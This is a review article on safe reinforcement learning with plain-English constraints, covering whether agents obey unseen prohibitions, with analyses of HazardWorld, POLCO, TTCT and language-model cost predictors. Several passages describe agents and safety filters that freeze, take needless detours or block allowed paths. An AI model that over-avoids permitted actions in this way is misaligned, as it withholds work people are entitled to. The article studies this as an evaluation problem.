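# Do agents trained on some written prohibitions respect new ones? Zero-shot generalisation to unseen constraints and phrasings

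## What it means to obey a prohibition never seen in training

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its surroundings and takes an action. The surroundings then change, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and training adjusts it to increase the total reward over an episode. Engineers have built strong game players and robot controllers with this method.

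A reward covers only what the designers want an agent to do. Safe reinforcement learning adds constraints, which are things the agent must avoid while it pursues its reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a cleaning robot that must not knock over a television, even one on the best path to a clean room. Usually an expert writes each constraint as a formula, and a new set of constraints requires a new round of training. The paper proposes writing constraints in plain English instead. Its example "Do not visit the lava before visiting the water" replaces a formula that few owners of a household robot could write, a sum over time steps that includes a condition on the past.

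A language-conditioned policy takes a text as input along with the observation, so one network can behave differently under different texts. An instruction ("go to the red ball") specifies what the agent should do, whereas a constraint text ("do not step on lava") specifies only what it should not do. The constraint is independent of the reward, which the agent must still discover how to earn, so the same lava ban can apply whether the agent is collecting keys or boxes. Obedience to a prohibition is harder to observe than obedience to an instruction, because the sign of it is that something did not happen, and there are many other reasons why it might not have.

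Researchers call it zero-shot generalisation when an agent trained on some written prohibitions also respects new ones without further training on them. Whether agents do this is an open problem.

### The objective and its metric

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a decision problem in which the agent maximises reward while its expected total cost stays below a limit. With a constraint text x, the problem reads:

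maximise J_R(π) = E[ Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t) ]

subject to J_C(π) = E[ Σ γ^t C(s_t, a_t, x) ] ≤ h_C(x)

Here π is the policy, s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t, and R is the reward function. The cost function C marks which states or actions violate the constraint, and h_C(x) is the limit the text sets. The discount factor γ gives later amounts less weight, though in their experiments Yang and colleagues discounted only the reward (with γ = 0.99) and counted costs in full. E is an average over episodes, so the limit applies to the average and not to each episode. Both C and h_C depend on the text. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, describe this dependence as a map from sentences to cost functions, in which two sentences with the same meaning share one cost function.

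The usual metric is the excess violation, max(0, J_C − h_C). It is zero for all policies within the limit, however far below it they stay.

In the grid version of HazardWorld, the benchmark of Yang and colleagues, the agent collects objects on a map with lava, water and grass, and each step onto a tile that the text prohibits counts as one violation. Suppose such a map has a single key worth 3 and three routes to it. The short route takes 8 steps and crosses three lava tiles, the middle route takes 14 steps and crosses two water tiles, and the long route takes 20 steps and crosses four grass tiles. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the short route earns 3 × 0.99^8, or about 2.77. The last four columns give the excess violation under four different texts.

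| Behaviour | Reward | "Never lava" | "Lava at most twice" | "Never water" | "Never grass" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route (lava) | 2.77 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle route (water) | 2.61 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Long route (grass) | 2.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Standing still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under "never lava" the best policy takes the middle route, and under "never water" or "never grass" it takes the short one.

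### Five kinds of novelty

Suppose the agent trained on maps like this one. Each training text banned lava or water, but never both, and set a limit of either zero steps or one. The maps also contained grass, but no text banned it. A test can then differ from training in at least five ways.

The mildest kind of unseen prohibition is a *new wording* of one the agent was trained on, such as "Keep your feet out of the molten rock". The cost function marks the same tiles, the limit is still zero, and the middle route is still the best. The agent has already learned the behaviour that the test requires and only has to match the new sentence to it.

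"Do not step on grass" is a *new hazard*, a prohibition on something that no training constraint prohibited. The cost function now penalises tiles that never carried a penalty in training. Training may even make this prohibition harder to obey, because grass was the only surface that was never penalised, so stepping onto it was the natural way to avoid both lava and water. A harder version of the test bans a tile, such as ice, that no training map contained.

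*Negation* can reverse the meaning of a training sentence while keeping nearly all its words. After "lava is not off limits, but water is", the short route is correct, and an agent that reacts only to the word "lava" takes a needless detour. Some negations, such as "It is not safe to walk on lava", have the same cost function as a sentence from training.

A *new combination* joins known constraints in a way that training did not. If an agent must "stay off both lava and water", only the long route is left, and that route was never the best choice under either ban alone. Constraints can also combine over time, as in "no water once you have touched lava", so that whether a step is allowed depends on what the agent did earlier.

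The last case is the *new budget*, where a budget is the number of times a constraint allows something. Under "lava at most three times", the cost function marks lava tiles exactly as in training, but the limit rises to three. The short route, which broke every trained limit on lava, is now permitted and best. To find this out, the agent has to take the number from the text and count the lava tiles it steps on.

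A cost function depends on a prohibition's meaning, not its wording, so a paraphrase changes neither C nor h_C. The other four kinds of novelty can change one or both, and then the agent needs behaviour that training never reinforced. Robotics researchers make a similar distinction. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) puts rephrasings that leave the required behaviour unchanged in their own category, and *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs* (2026) excludes wording-only changes from its analysis, partly because language models alone can handle them more easily.

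A claim of generalisation to "unseen constraints" means little unless we know what the test held out. Yang and colleagues, for example, evaluated their agents on unseen texts, but those texts described the same set of constraints as in training. Their evaluation tested new wording, combined with a new reward in the main experiments, and provides no evidence either way about new hazards.

### Three links between a sentence and a detour

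To obey a written prohibition, an agent has to do three things, and it can fail at any one of them while succeeding at the others. It has to understand what the text prohibits (lava), recognise it in what it perceives (these orange tiles are lava), and avoid the tiles while still reaching the key.

Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), in *From Words to Safety*, built a navigation system for mobile robots in which each link is a separate module that can be examined alone. A language model turns the sentence into a structured specification, a perception module finds the named objects in camera images, and a safety filter enforces the specification by replacing a policy's proposed action when it predicts a violation. The language model produced a correct specification in 52 of 60 attempts and asked the user for clarification in the other eight, so the first link worked well in these tests. Many of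 the remaining problems arose in perception and the filter.

Most trained agents have no such separation between the three links, so a good result on one can be mistaken for a good result on all three. In the experiments of Lou and colleagues, a program with fixed templates translates the agent's observation into a sentence before the language model compares it with the constraint. Their results are therefore informative about reading constraints and learning to avoid what they prohibit, but much less so about perception, most of which the templates handled.

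A system's link to perception can also look sound when it isn't. *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) audits a safety score that compares camera frames from simulated driving with captions of safe and dangerous scenes. The score dropped about twenty steps before a collision. But on the same policies, it dropped by 1.37 standard deviations when hazards were far away and by only 0.34, not clearly different from zero, when they were near. Tetteh and Fleming's explanation is that the score mostly tracks how closely a frame resembles the racetrack scene that all the captions share. A car drifting off course changes that resemblance well before any obstacle comes close.

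A network can encode what an instruction means without acting on it. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four robot policies in simulation, keeping each scene the same but requesting a different visible, reachable object. The policies went to the old target in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and to the new one in at most 13.0%. Yet in the two policies whose internal activations they examined, a simple classifier could identify the newly requested object from those activations almost without error. It is less clear where the failure occurred. In one example the network's attention stayed on the old object, which points to perception, but Jiang and colleagues do not claim a cause.

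Those tests used instructions, so their results may not carry over to prohibitions. Some direct evidence comes from *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026), which reports that explicit safety constraints can have little effect on the actions of a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a robot policy that maps images and a written instruction to actions.

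### When few violations mean little

A low violation count can mislead. In the simplest case, the last row of the table above, an agent violates nothing, whatever the text, because it stands still. In the robot version of HazardWorld, an agent that chose actions at random committed few violations because it hardly moved, and it earned correspondingly little reward. Yang and colleagues also note that heavy penalties for violations can produce trained agents that do not move.

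Over-avoidance is harder to spot when the agent does move. An agent on the example map that always takes the long route over grass reaches the key every time, with zero excess violation under "never lava", "lava at most twice" and "never water". It could do all this without any text, and only "never grass" would reveal the problem. Training can easily produce such an agent, since avoiding everything that was ever banned violates none of the training texts. If a test reported only violations, the agent would appear to understand new wordings, combinations and budgets.

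Mild overcaution may explain why, in some tasks, Lou and colleagues' agents violated fewer constraints than agents trained on the true costs. They suggest that the cost predictor raised false alarms over risky but allowed actions, which taught the agents extra caution. Feng and colleagues recorded no violations under vague warnings such as "be extra careful near stairs", but the robot reached its goal in only 60% of runs. In half of the failures, the system had marked too large an area as off limits. In the other half, the filter kept overriding the planner although a path existed. Counting only violations would have hidden these failures, though the sample was tiny, with five runs for each of two instructions.

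Reward is therefore the minimum control. Measuring it will identify an agent that freezes but may miss one that takes the long route, which earns only slightly less reward (2.45 against 2.61).

A second control is a policy that ignores the text. Yang and colleagues trained one for reward only, and its many violations show that pursuing reward on their maps leads an agent into prohibited tiles. Otherwise, a low violation count would not be evidence of obedience. A stricter control would train an agent on the costs but withhold the text, to measure how much general caution alone reduces violations. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) made a similar comparison for instructions. It compared VLA models that received images and text with the same models on images alone, and found evidence that they infer the task from the scene. Tetteh and Fleming's audit included a placebo, which replaced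 the output of their safety score with a constant. The driving agent still had fewer catastrophes than one without any score, with no detectable difference between the constant and the real score. The reduction was smaller than their design could reliably detect, so it is weak evidence for a benefit, but it is better evidence that a lower crash rate does not prove an agent perceives hazards.

The most informative control keeps the scene the same and changes the constraint. If the text matters, the agent should cross lava under "never water" and avoid it under "never lava". Lou and colleagues used a map that allows this comparison, full of lava with one winding safe path. The agent must keep to the path under a lava ban but may walk anywhere under any other text. Tabbara and colleagues ran the control directly on a safety filter for a simulated robot arm. They put two objects on the table,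 named one in the constraint, and drove the arm towards each in turn. In a pick-and-place task, the arm touched the unnamed object in 74% of runs and the named one in 26%, so the filter was not simply blocking all contact. With objects that were not in the filter's training data, the arm touched the unnamed object in 60% of runs and the named one in 52%, which narrowed the gap from 48 percentage points to 8. The filter had also become more restrictive towards the unnamed object, which the collision rate alone could not have shown.

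*InstructMove* (2026) includes empty prompts and prompts that name an absent object in its test of instruction following. The VLA model tested could find a newly described target, but it also often grasped something when the prompt gave it no valid target. A prohibition benchmark could similarly ban a hazard that is not on the map, which should leave the agent's behaviour unchanged.

### Three views of what carries over

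Yang and colleagues take the view that an agent should learn to interpret constraints in a separate module, which it can reuse when the task changes. Lou and colleagues take the view that the understanding should come from a pretrained language model, one already trained on large text corpora before it is used in an agent, because that text contains most of the ways people phrase a ban. The third view is that the prohibition should first be translated into linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences such as "never a" or "avoid a until b". *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) pursues zero-shot generalisation to arbitrary requirements of this form. The three views differ on whether an agent can obey a new combination of familiar bans, whether it can handle a "not" it hasn't seen before, whether it can obey a ban on a hazard that was not prohibited in training, and whether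 it can follow a new numerical limit.

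## The case for a separate constraint interpreter

Suppose the designer of the agent on the example map changes the task so that the key subtracts 3 points instead of adding 3. The agent should now avoid the key, but "never lava" still means what it did before. Yang and colleagues use this difference to argue for a separate constraint interpreter, on the grounds that "modularity enables reuse". If one network learns both to read constraints and to earn reward, both abilities depend on the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and retraining it for a new task can damage its ability to read constraints. If a separate module reads the constraints, the designer can retrain only the rest of the agent.

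This argument is about new tasks. Whether the module also helps with new prohibitions depends on which sentences it can interpret beyond those it was trained on.

### From penalties to limits

An earlier system had already used a separate network for part of the reading. Prakash, Waytowich and colleagues (2020), in *Guiding Safe Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Structured Language Constraints*, trained agents on constraints written in structured language, a restricted form of English, to spare designers from hand-crafting rewards for each task. Their constraint checker learns from labelled examples to predict whether a trajectory, the record of states and actions in an episode, violates a given sentence. Each predicted violation adds a negative reward, and the agent learns from the total reward. Prakash and colleagues reported that their agents could solve tasks while following the constraints,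 and could transfer these skills to other tasks.

Yang and colleagues share the motivation but object to turning constraints into negative rewards, because this mixes the constraints with the task reward. On the example map, the short route over three lava tiles earns 2.77 and the middle route earns 2.61, so under "never lava" a penalty of about 0.054 per tile is enough to make the detour worthwhile (ignoring any discount on the penalties). If the key is worth 30 instead of 3, the penalty has to be about 0.54, and an agent trained with the old penalty will learn to cross the lava again. A huge penalty would work in both cases, but the agent might then learn not to move at all. The condition J_C ≤ h_C does not depend on the key's value.

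### The HazardWorld benchmark

Yang and colleagues knew of no dataset for testing agents on textual constraints, so they built HazardWorld. In the grid version, each map has 13 × 13 cells including the walls, and is scattered with lava, water and grass. The agent sees only the 7 × 7 cells around it and can move in four directions to collect a ball worth 1, a box worth 2 and a key worth 3.

The robot version uses a physics simulator. Its agent has one control to drive forward and one to turn, and it observes 109 numbers, including its position, its velocity and lidar distances to nearby objects. It earns 4 points for reaching a goal. The constraint texts concern five kinds of object: puddles, vases, pillars, buttons and moving cubes called gremlins. The agent receives a penalty of 1 for bumping into a prohibited object.

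The texts came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw a picture of the environment and a few facts defining one constraint, then told another person what that person could or could not do. There were three types of constraint.

| Type | Facts given to the worker (grid version) | Example of a resulting text |
|---|---|---|
| Budgetary | A dangerous tile and a number of permitted steps, from 0 to 5 | "You can get in lava, but only once." |
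| Relational | A dangerous tile and a minimum distance | "Always stay 1 step away from lava" |
| Sequential | A trigger tile and a tile that becomes dangerous once the agent touches the trigger | "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass." |

This procedure produced free-form English and some unusable text. An undergraduate removed texts that were off-topic or did not clearly describe what to avoid, such as "asdf" and "move foreward". This left 984 texts for the grid and 2,381 for the robot, at a total cost of about $1,500.

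Yang and colleagues then split the texts at random, with 80% for training and 20% for evaluation. The grid had 787 training texts and 197 evaluation texts, and the robot had 1,905 and 476. On the grid, each training text appeared with about 13 different maps on average, which makes it hard for an agent to associate a sentence with a particular layout.

The evaluation split holds out wordings, but no hazard, budget or type of constraint. According to the paper's description of the task setup, "The set of possible constraints C is the same as seen in training". The introduction is less exact. It describes the textual constraints for training and evaluation as disjoint, which a reader could easily take to mean that the prohibitions are new.

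The workers' prompts allow a rough estimate of how many distinct meanings the grid constraints had. Three tiles with six possible budgets make 18 budgetary constraints, and three triggers with three dangerous tiles make at most nine sequential ones. The published examples of relational constraints go up to a distance of three, which would add about ten more. If that is right, the 787 training texts covered fewer than forty meanings, with about twenty sentences for each. A random split would almost certainly put every meaning in the training set many times. Yang and colleagues do not mention removing near-duplicates, so some test sentences may differ from a training sentence by only a word or two.

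### From a sentence to a mask

The POLCO agent (Policy Optimization with Language COnstraints) has a constraint interpreter and a policy network. The interpreter uses the text and the observation to predict what is forbidden, and the policy network chooses the actions.

On the grid, the interpreter first compresses the constraint text into five numbers using an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes a sentence word by word and keeps a running summary. It attaches these numbers to every cell of the agent's 7 × 7 view, next to the three numbers that encode what the cell contains. A convolutional network, a type of network suited to grids and images, processes the resulting 7 × 7 × 8 block and predicts whether each of the 49 cells contains something the text prohibits. These predictions form the constraint mask. If the text bans lava and three lava tiles are in view, a correct mask has a 1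 in those three cells and a 0 in the other 46.

The interpreter also needs memory to handle sequential constraints. Under "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass", water is allowed until the agent steps on grass, after which the mask should mark it. For these constraints, the interpreter has an extra LSTM that stores information about the states the agent has visited.

Another LSTM predicts the limit h_C from the text, and POLCO uses this limit to track how much of the budget the agent has used. The policy network receives the view, the mask, this running record and the predicted limit, and outputs a probability for each of the four moves.

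The policy network never receives the text of the constraint. If the interpreter produces the same mask and limit for "Keep your feet out of the molten rock" as for "never lava", the policy network receives the same input and behaves the same way, so only the interpreter has to handle new wording. An end-to-end network doesn't guarantee this, because a paraphrase can shift its internal activations in ways that also affect how it collects keys.

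The robot has no grid to put a mask on, so the interpreter instead predicts which object the text prohibits. POLCO converts this prediction into a one-hot code, a list of numbers with a 1 in that object's position and 0 everywhere else. The policy network has to learn which lidar readings to steer away from for each code. This adaptation affects what POLCO could do with a hazard that has no position in the code.

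### Training the interpreter first

POLCO's training has two stages. In the first, an agent that chooses its actions at random explores the maps, and the interpreter learns from the resulting episodes. For each view and text, the true cost function supplies the correct mask. With y_ij for the correct label of cell (i, j), and ŷ_ij for the interpreter's predicted probability that the cell is prohibited, training minimises

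L = −E[ (1/49) Σ_ij ( y_ij log ŷ_ij + (1 − y_ij) log(1 − ŷ_ij) ) ]

This is the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions. A lava cell contributes about 0.11 to the sum if the interpreter gives it a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the interpreter gives it 0.1. The loss for the predicted limit is its squared difference from the true h_C. The first stage took 5,000 episodes of at most 200 steps each, in which the agent moved without regard to any constraint. That is acceptable in a simulator but would not be in a real home, where the agent could damage a television.

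In the second stage, the policy network learns to act, using costs supplied by the trained interpreter. Yang and colleagues used projection-based constrained policy optimisation (PCPO), which repeatedly updates the policy to earn more reward, then moves it to the closest policy within the cost limit, measuring closeness by how much the action probabilities differ. They trained the interpreter first because a policy trained alongside it could adapt to masks that were still wrong, which they observed in their experiments.

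Later papers describe POLCO's need for labels in conflicting ways. Lou and colleagues write in their review of earlier work that the method did not require ground-truth costs, but this is true only of the second stage. The first stage uses the true cost function throughout, so although end users can write constraints in plain English instead of formulas, a developer still has to write a program that computes violations for every training constraint.

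Under this arrangement, the policy also inherits the interpreter's mistakes. If water is banned but the mask omits it, the policy trains as though water were allowed, and the second stage has no other signal that could correct the error.

### The two evaluations

The most important comparison is with a merged model, which Yang and colleagues call constraint fusion. One network encodes the agent's view, an LSTM encodes the text, and a final network turns the two joined vectors into an action. The merged model has no mask and no predicted limit. Yang and colleagues gave it almost the same number of parameters as POLCO and, on the grid, trained it with the same algorithm, PCPO. The other comparisons were a merged model trained only for reward and an agent that moves at random.

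The main evaluation used a new task as well as new texts. On the grid, the reward for the key changed from +3 to −3. The robot maps had four additional goals, for a maximum reward of 20. Yang and colleagues kept the interpreter fixed but trained the policy further on the new task, with the evaluation texts as input and without penalties from the true cost function. The test can fairly be called zero-shot for the interpreter, but not for the policy, which had already trained with the texts used to score it.

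On the grid, POLCO had fewer excess violations and earned more reward than the alternatives for all three types of constraint. The merged model trained with PCPO had more violations and usually failed to improve its reward. On the robot maps, POLCO earned more reward with fewer violations in most cases. One exception was budgetary constraints with a limit of zero, where the model trained only for reward earned the most but committed a very large number of violations.

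The second evaluation, on the grid only, kept the training reward and changed only the texts. Yang and colleagues mention no fine-tuning, so it appears to be a zero-shot test of how the whole agent handles new wordings. They present it as an additional point of comparison, but it is the more useful of the two evaluations for this report's question. POLCO had the fewest violations at every limit they tried. For relational and sequential constraints, it also earned the most reward among the agents that stayed within the limit. The merged model satisfied the relational constraints but earned relatively little reward, as one would expect from an agent that keeps its distance from everything.

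Their abstract reports up to 11 times more reward and 1.8 times fewer violations than existing approaches. The introduction puts "up to" before the second figure as well, so both are best cases, not averages. The reward ratio is also less impressive than it looks, because whichever environment it comes from, it mostly reflects a competing method that collected almost nothing. With a key worth −3, an agent can collect at most 3 points on a grid map, so an agent with one eleventh of POLCO's reward earned at most 0.27, far less than a single ball is worth. The equivalent limits are 0.55 on the grid with the original rewards and 1.8 on the robot maps, where one goal is worth 4.

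None of these results has error bars. In their paper's checklist, Yang and colleagues marked the question about error bars as not applicable and explained that they followed the usual style of machine learning papers. Reinforcement learning results often vary a good deal between training runs that differ only in their random seed. This variation probably doesn't explain large gaps, such as the one between POLCO and the agent that ignores constraints, but it might explain smaller ones.

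### What the ablation measures

Yang and colleagues ran an ablation, removing one part of the system at a time to see what each contributed. They used the true masks and limits instead of the interpreter's predictions, so that the interpreter's errors could not affect the outcome. The full model averaged 5.12% more reward and 2.22% fewer violations than the ablated versions. Without the constraint mask, the excess violation was 66.67% higher than the full model's. The version of the paper published in 2021 labels the experiment as covering only budgetary constraints.

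The last percentage represents a small absolute increase, because the full model's excess violation was close to zero. For instance, a rise from 0.03 to 0.05 per episode would be a 66.67% increase. Even without the mask, the policy can still get some of the text's meaning from the running record of the budget, which covers the same 7 × 7 cells and usually has non-zero values exactly where the prohibited tiles are.

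The ablation shows that the policy network can act on a correct mask. Given perfect interpretation, the agent exceeded its limits very little, so the third link from the previous section, avoiding the hazard while still collecting reward, mostly worked for budgetary constraints on the grid. The ablation does not test the first link. A natural test would compare the interpreter's accuracy on the 197 unseen texts with its accuracy on the 787 training texts. Yang and colleagues do not report this comparison, so we don't know how much new wording reduced accuracy, if at all.

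### Why did the merged model fail?

Yang and colleagues conclude that combining the text with the observation is not enough to learn an effective representation of constraints. The merged model's results support this for a network of that size, trained that way. They are weaker evidence that separating the constraint interpreter explains POLCO's better performance, because POLCO had a second advantage.

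The interpreter learned from 49 labels for every view, each indicating whether a particular cell was prohibited. The merged model had to work out from a cost signal which word and which tile were responsible. That is a much harder learning problem, whatever the architecture. A merged model could have been trained on the same labels, for example by predicting the mask as an additional output. If it had still failed on unseen texts, the case for a separate module would be far stronger. Yang and colleagues list the opposite control, a separate interpreter trained without labels, as future work.

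The main evaluation may also have been unfair to the merged model. The policies received no penalties from the true cost function while they practised the new task. POLCO could estimate costs from its predicted masks, but the merged model had nothing comparable, and the paper does not explain what, if anything, replaced its cost signal. Some of the merged model's violations may therefore come from training in which it had no incentive to avoid them. Being able to estimate costs is arguably a benefit of having an interpreter, since it lets an agent keep training safely when nobody is there to label violations, but it is a different benefit from understanding new sentences. The same-reward evaluation avoids this problem, and POLCO had the fewest violations there too, which is the best reason to think that the interpreter helped the agent understand the text.

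Neither evaluation withholds the text or changes the constraint on the same map, the stricter controls described in the previous section, so it is unclear how much of POLCO's low violation count comes from general caution. Its higher reward makes extreme caution unlikely.

### Hazards that are not on the list

A mask trained on labels can only cover the kinds of cell that were labelled. On the grid, every 1 in every training mask was on lava, water or grass. If a map contained ice and the text banned it, the interpreter would not have been trained on any sentence that prohibits ice cells. It might mark nothing, or mark whichever familiar tile the sentence most resembles. HazardWorld contains no such case, so good results on it don't show which would happen.

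The vocabulary is similarly limited. As far as the paper describes it, the grid interpreter learned its English from 787 sentences about three surfaces. If none of them contained the word "molten", the interpreter could not use that word to identify lava. Lou and colleagues call a model trained with this kind of supervision incapable of handling free-form or new constraints. That claim is too strong for new wordings, since the HazardWorld texts were free-form and POLCO did comparatively well on unseen ones. It is more plausible for sentences far from the training data and for new hazards.

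The two versions of POLCO differ in how easily someone could fix this. The grid policy receives a map of forbidden cells. In principle, a better interpreter could mark an ice tile on that map, and the existing policy might avoid it because it learned to walk around marked cells. It might not, since the policy also sees what each cell contains and may have learned separate habits for lava, water and grass. Giving the trained policy a correct map for a new kind of tile would be a straightforward test. The robot's policy instead receives the identity of the prohibited object as one of five codes. A sixth object has no code, and if a programmer added one, the policy would have no trained response to it. A separate interpreter therefore helps with new hazards only if it tells the policy where the danger is. If it passes on only a name from a fixed list, the policy still has to learn how to handle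 each new hazard.

POLCO uses one interpreter design for budgetary and relational constraints and another for sequential ones. Yang and colleagues count this flexibility as an advantage, but Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Text to Trajectory*, object that earlier methods cannot handle all textual constraints within one framework. Their objection is reasonable, because the paper on POLCO describes no component that decides which interpreter a sentence needs. A user who types "no water once you have touched lava" would presumably rely on a programmer to have chosen the sequential interpreter, which has memory.

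### What replaced the labelled mask

Yang and colleagues published their results in 2020 and 2021, using small networks trained on a machine with an Intel Core i7 processor. They considered HazardWorld far from solved, especially for complex constraints and for observations richer than a grid. For camera images, they proposed using object segmentation to draw a box around each object and filling the boxes of prohibited objects with 1s, but they did not test this. Although the numbers are now mainly of historical interest, the design has had successors. The ones described here kept some form of separation but dropped the mask that POLCO learned from the true cost function.

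Dong and colleagues' system, the Trajectory-level Textual Constraints Translator (TTCT), learns from trajectories paired with sentences they violate. One network encodes a trajectory's states and actions as a vector, and a pretrained language model encodes the sentence as another. Training moves the vectors of matching pairs together and those of mismatched pairs apart, so a small distance between two vectors comes to indicate a violation. The method needs no labels for the hazards in individual observations, but it still needs labels showing which sentences each training trajectory violates.

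When a trajectory is judged only as a whole, the agent gets feedback late. Under "Don't touch lava after you touch grass", it incurs no cost until it reaches the lava, although touching the grass is what triggered the prohibition. TTCT therefore has a second component that spreads the predicted cost over the earlier steps, according to how strongly each one resembles progress towards a violation. In grid and 3D navigation tasks, Dong and colleagues report violation rates up to four times lower than those of agents trained on the true costs, with comparable reward. The comparison partly measures the value of earlier feedback, because the true cost in their setting is given only at the moment of violation, whereas TTCT gives feedback at each step.

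The TTCT paper presents its constraints as more general than previous ones, which it describes as limited to a single state or entity. That understates the range of HazardWorld, whose texts already included "You can get in lava, but only once" and bans that depend on earlier steps. TTCT adds a single model for all these kinds of constraint, and a representation that does not depend on a list of hazardous tiles.

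*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) also separates constraints from the reward, for agents that work in text. It proposes learning natural language constraints from positive and negative demonstrations as a primary step, and infers the task's reward function separately. In a text-based navigation environment where the danger zones change, the agent committed fewer violations after the change when it followed a safe path. Moving a danger zone only puts a known kind of hazard in a new place, so this experiment does not test a new prohibition either.

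Lou and colleagues kept a separate module for predicting costs but replaced the recurrent network that processes the sentence with pretrained language models, which were trained on many uses of words like "molten" before being used with the agent.

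## The case for pretrained language models

Designers cannot collect labelled constraints in every wording a user might choose, so the argument for pretraining is that an agent should get its knowledge of English from a language model instead. The agent uses the model's embedding of a text, which is a list of numbers (a vector) computed from that text. Texts with related meanings tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. This is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and about 0 for unrelated ones. If "Keep your feet out of the molten rock" has nearly the same embedding as "never lava", a policy that takes the embedding as input should behave almost identically under both, even if no label from the environment connected the two sentences.

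### Synonyms and typing errors

Some clear evidence for this idea comes from work on goals rather than prohibitions. In *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text*, Hill, Mokrá and colleagues (2020) trained agents in a simulated 3D room on commands generated from templates, then tested them on commands that people had phrased in their own words. In the finding task, the agent received a command such as "Find a pillow" and had to lift the correct one of two objects. In the putting task, it had to place one of three movable objects on a bed or a tray, as in "Put a mug on the tray".

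The tests used the same task with different wording. Native English speakers supplied synonyms for the nouns, such as "cushion" for "pillow". Crowd workers also typed their own phrases, some with errors, such as "Keep the cup in atub". The training commands for the putting task contained 19 different words, compared with 180 in the human commands.

The agents differed mainly in how they encoded the command. Some used a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, trained from scratch with the rest of the agent. Others used BERT, a pretrained model that represents each word based on the words around it. An intermediate version used only BERT's basic word vectors, which are the same in every sentence. In some versions, Hill and colleagues added typing noise to the training commands by replacing 1% of the characters with ones from neighbouring keys. The table shows the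 percentage of test episodes that each agent completed correctly.

| Text encoder | Finding: synonym | Finding: human phrase | Putting: both nouns replaced | Putting: human command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50 | 50 | 17 | 17 |
| Transformer, no pretraining | 57 | 66 | 10 | 42 |
| The same, with typing noise | 64 | 69 | 13 | 56 |
| Pretrained word vectors | 62 | 64 | 36 | 55 |
| BERT | 77 | 76 | 57 | 49 |
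| BERT with an extra attention layer and typing noise | 74 | 73 | 70 | 70 |
| Human testers | – | 75 | – | 69 |

All these agents scored between 86% and 99% on the commands they had trained on, so most of the differences come from the new wording. Pretraining helped most when both nouns were new. In that case, BERT reached 57%, while the transformer without pretraining did worse than random placement.

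The results for typed commands are less favourable to pretraining alone. BERT by itself completed 49% of them, while a transformer trained with typing noise but without pretraining completed 56%. BERT with an extra layer and typing noise reached 70%, about the same as people, though the human figure is a rough estimate from five testers. Pretraining gave the agent a vocabulary, but the agent also seems to have needed some irregularity in its own training data to cope with messy input.

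Hill and colleagues kept BERT's weights frozen throughout. Reinforcement learning requires a very large number of updates, and they expected that making them on template sentences would overfit BERT to the templates. This precaution matters for prohibitions too, because some of the systems below adjust their language model on template sentences.

Success with goals might not carry over to prohibitions. In the finding task, the agent only has to choose between two objects, so "cushion" only needs to be closer in meaning to the pillow than to the other object. With a prohibition, the agent has to judge separately whether the text covers each thing it might touch, and it may cover none of them.

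### Detecting a violation by resemblance

Lou and colleagues used pretrained models to predict costs for prohibitions. Suppose a user writes "My boots are fine on grass and in water, but lava would melt them". GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model, first condenses this into a short sentence, such as "Do not step on lava". A small pretrained sentence encoder then converts the short sentence into an embedding h_c. Meanwhile, the template program mentioned earlier describes the agent's situation in words, perhaps "The agent stepped on lava", and the same encoder converts the description into an embedding h_o. The predicted cost is

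ĉ = 1 if cos(h_c, h_o) > T, and 0 otherwise

The threshold T was 0.4 on the grid and 0.55 in a robot navigation task. The method relies on the description of a violation resembling the sentence that prohibits it. (Resemblance of this kind may be a poor guide when the sentence contains a "not" that changes its meaning, which is a separate problem.)

An off-the-shelf encoder may place two different bans close together because both are short warnings about terrain. Lou and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on pairs of constraints, with the loss

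L = ½ (Y − cos(h_1, h_2))²

where h_1 and h_2 are the embeddings of the two constraints. Y is 1 if they prohibit the same thing and 0 if they don't. Training on this loss pulls paraphrases together and pushes different bans apart.

The policy then learns from the predicted costs through a penalty with an adjustable weight. The weight rises while the predicted costs exceed the allowed budget and falls when they are below it, so nobody has to choose a new fixed penalty for each task.

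Lou and colleagues emphasise that their method needs no ground-truth costs at any stage, so it avoids the labelling that POLCO's masks require. But people still provide knowledge about the hazards when they decide whether the two constraints in a pair prohibit the same thing, and when they write templates that name the surface under the agent's feet.

### How much comes from pretraining?

On grid maps with randomly scattered hazards, the fine-tuned cost predictor detected 98.0% of true violations (its recall), and 89.8% of the violations it flagged were real (its precision). Without fine-tuning, recall was 86.6% and precision 87.4%. Fine-tuning therefore cut the share of missed violations from 13.4% to 2.0%, which matters because the policy receives no penalty for a violation that the predictor misses.

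The lower figure is arguably more informative about new wording. Each task had 20 constraints, which make 190 pairs, and the fine-tuning drew 1,280 pairs. Lou and colleagues mention no separate set of texts for this step, so the encoder that scored 98.0% had probably trained on the same constraints it was tested on. The encoder that scored 86.6% had not trained on any of them, yet it still caught most violations. That is decent evidence that pretraining helps, although GPT-3.5 had condensed the texts first and the threshold may have been chosen to suit them.

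The condensing step also cut violations from 6.8 to 3.2 per episode on the map full of lava with one winding safe path, for similar reward. This step could be the system's best protection against unfamiliar wording. If GPT-3.5 turns "Keep your feet out of the molten rock" into the same short sentence as a training constraint, the encoder and the policy never receive the new wording.

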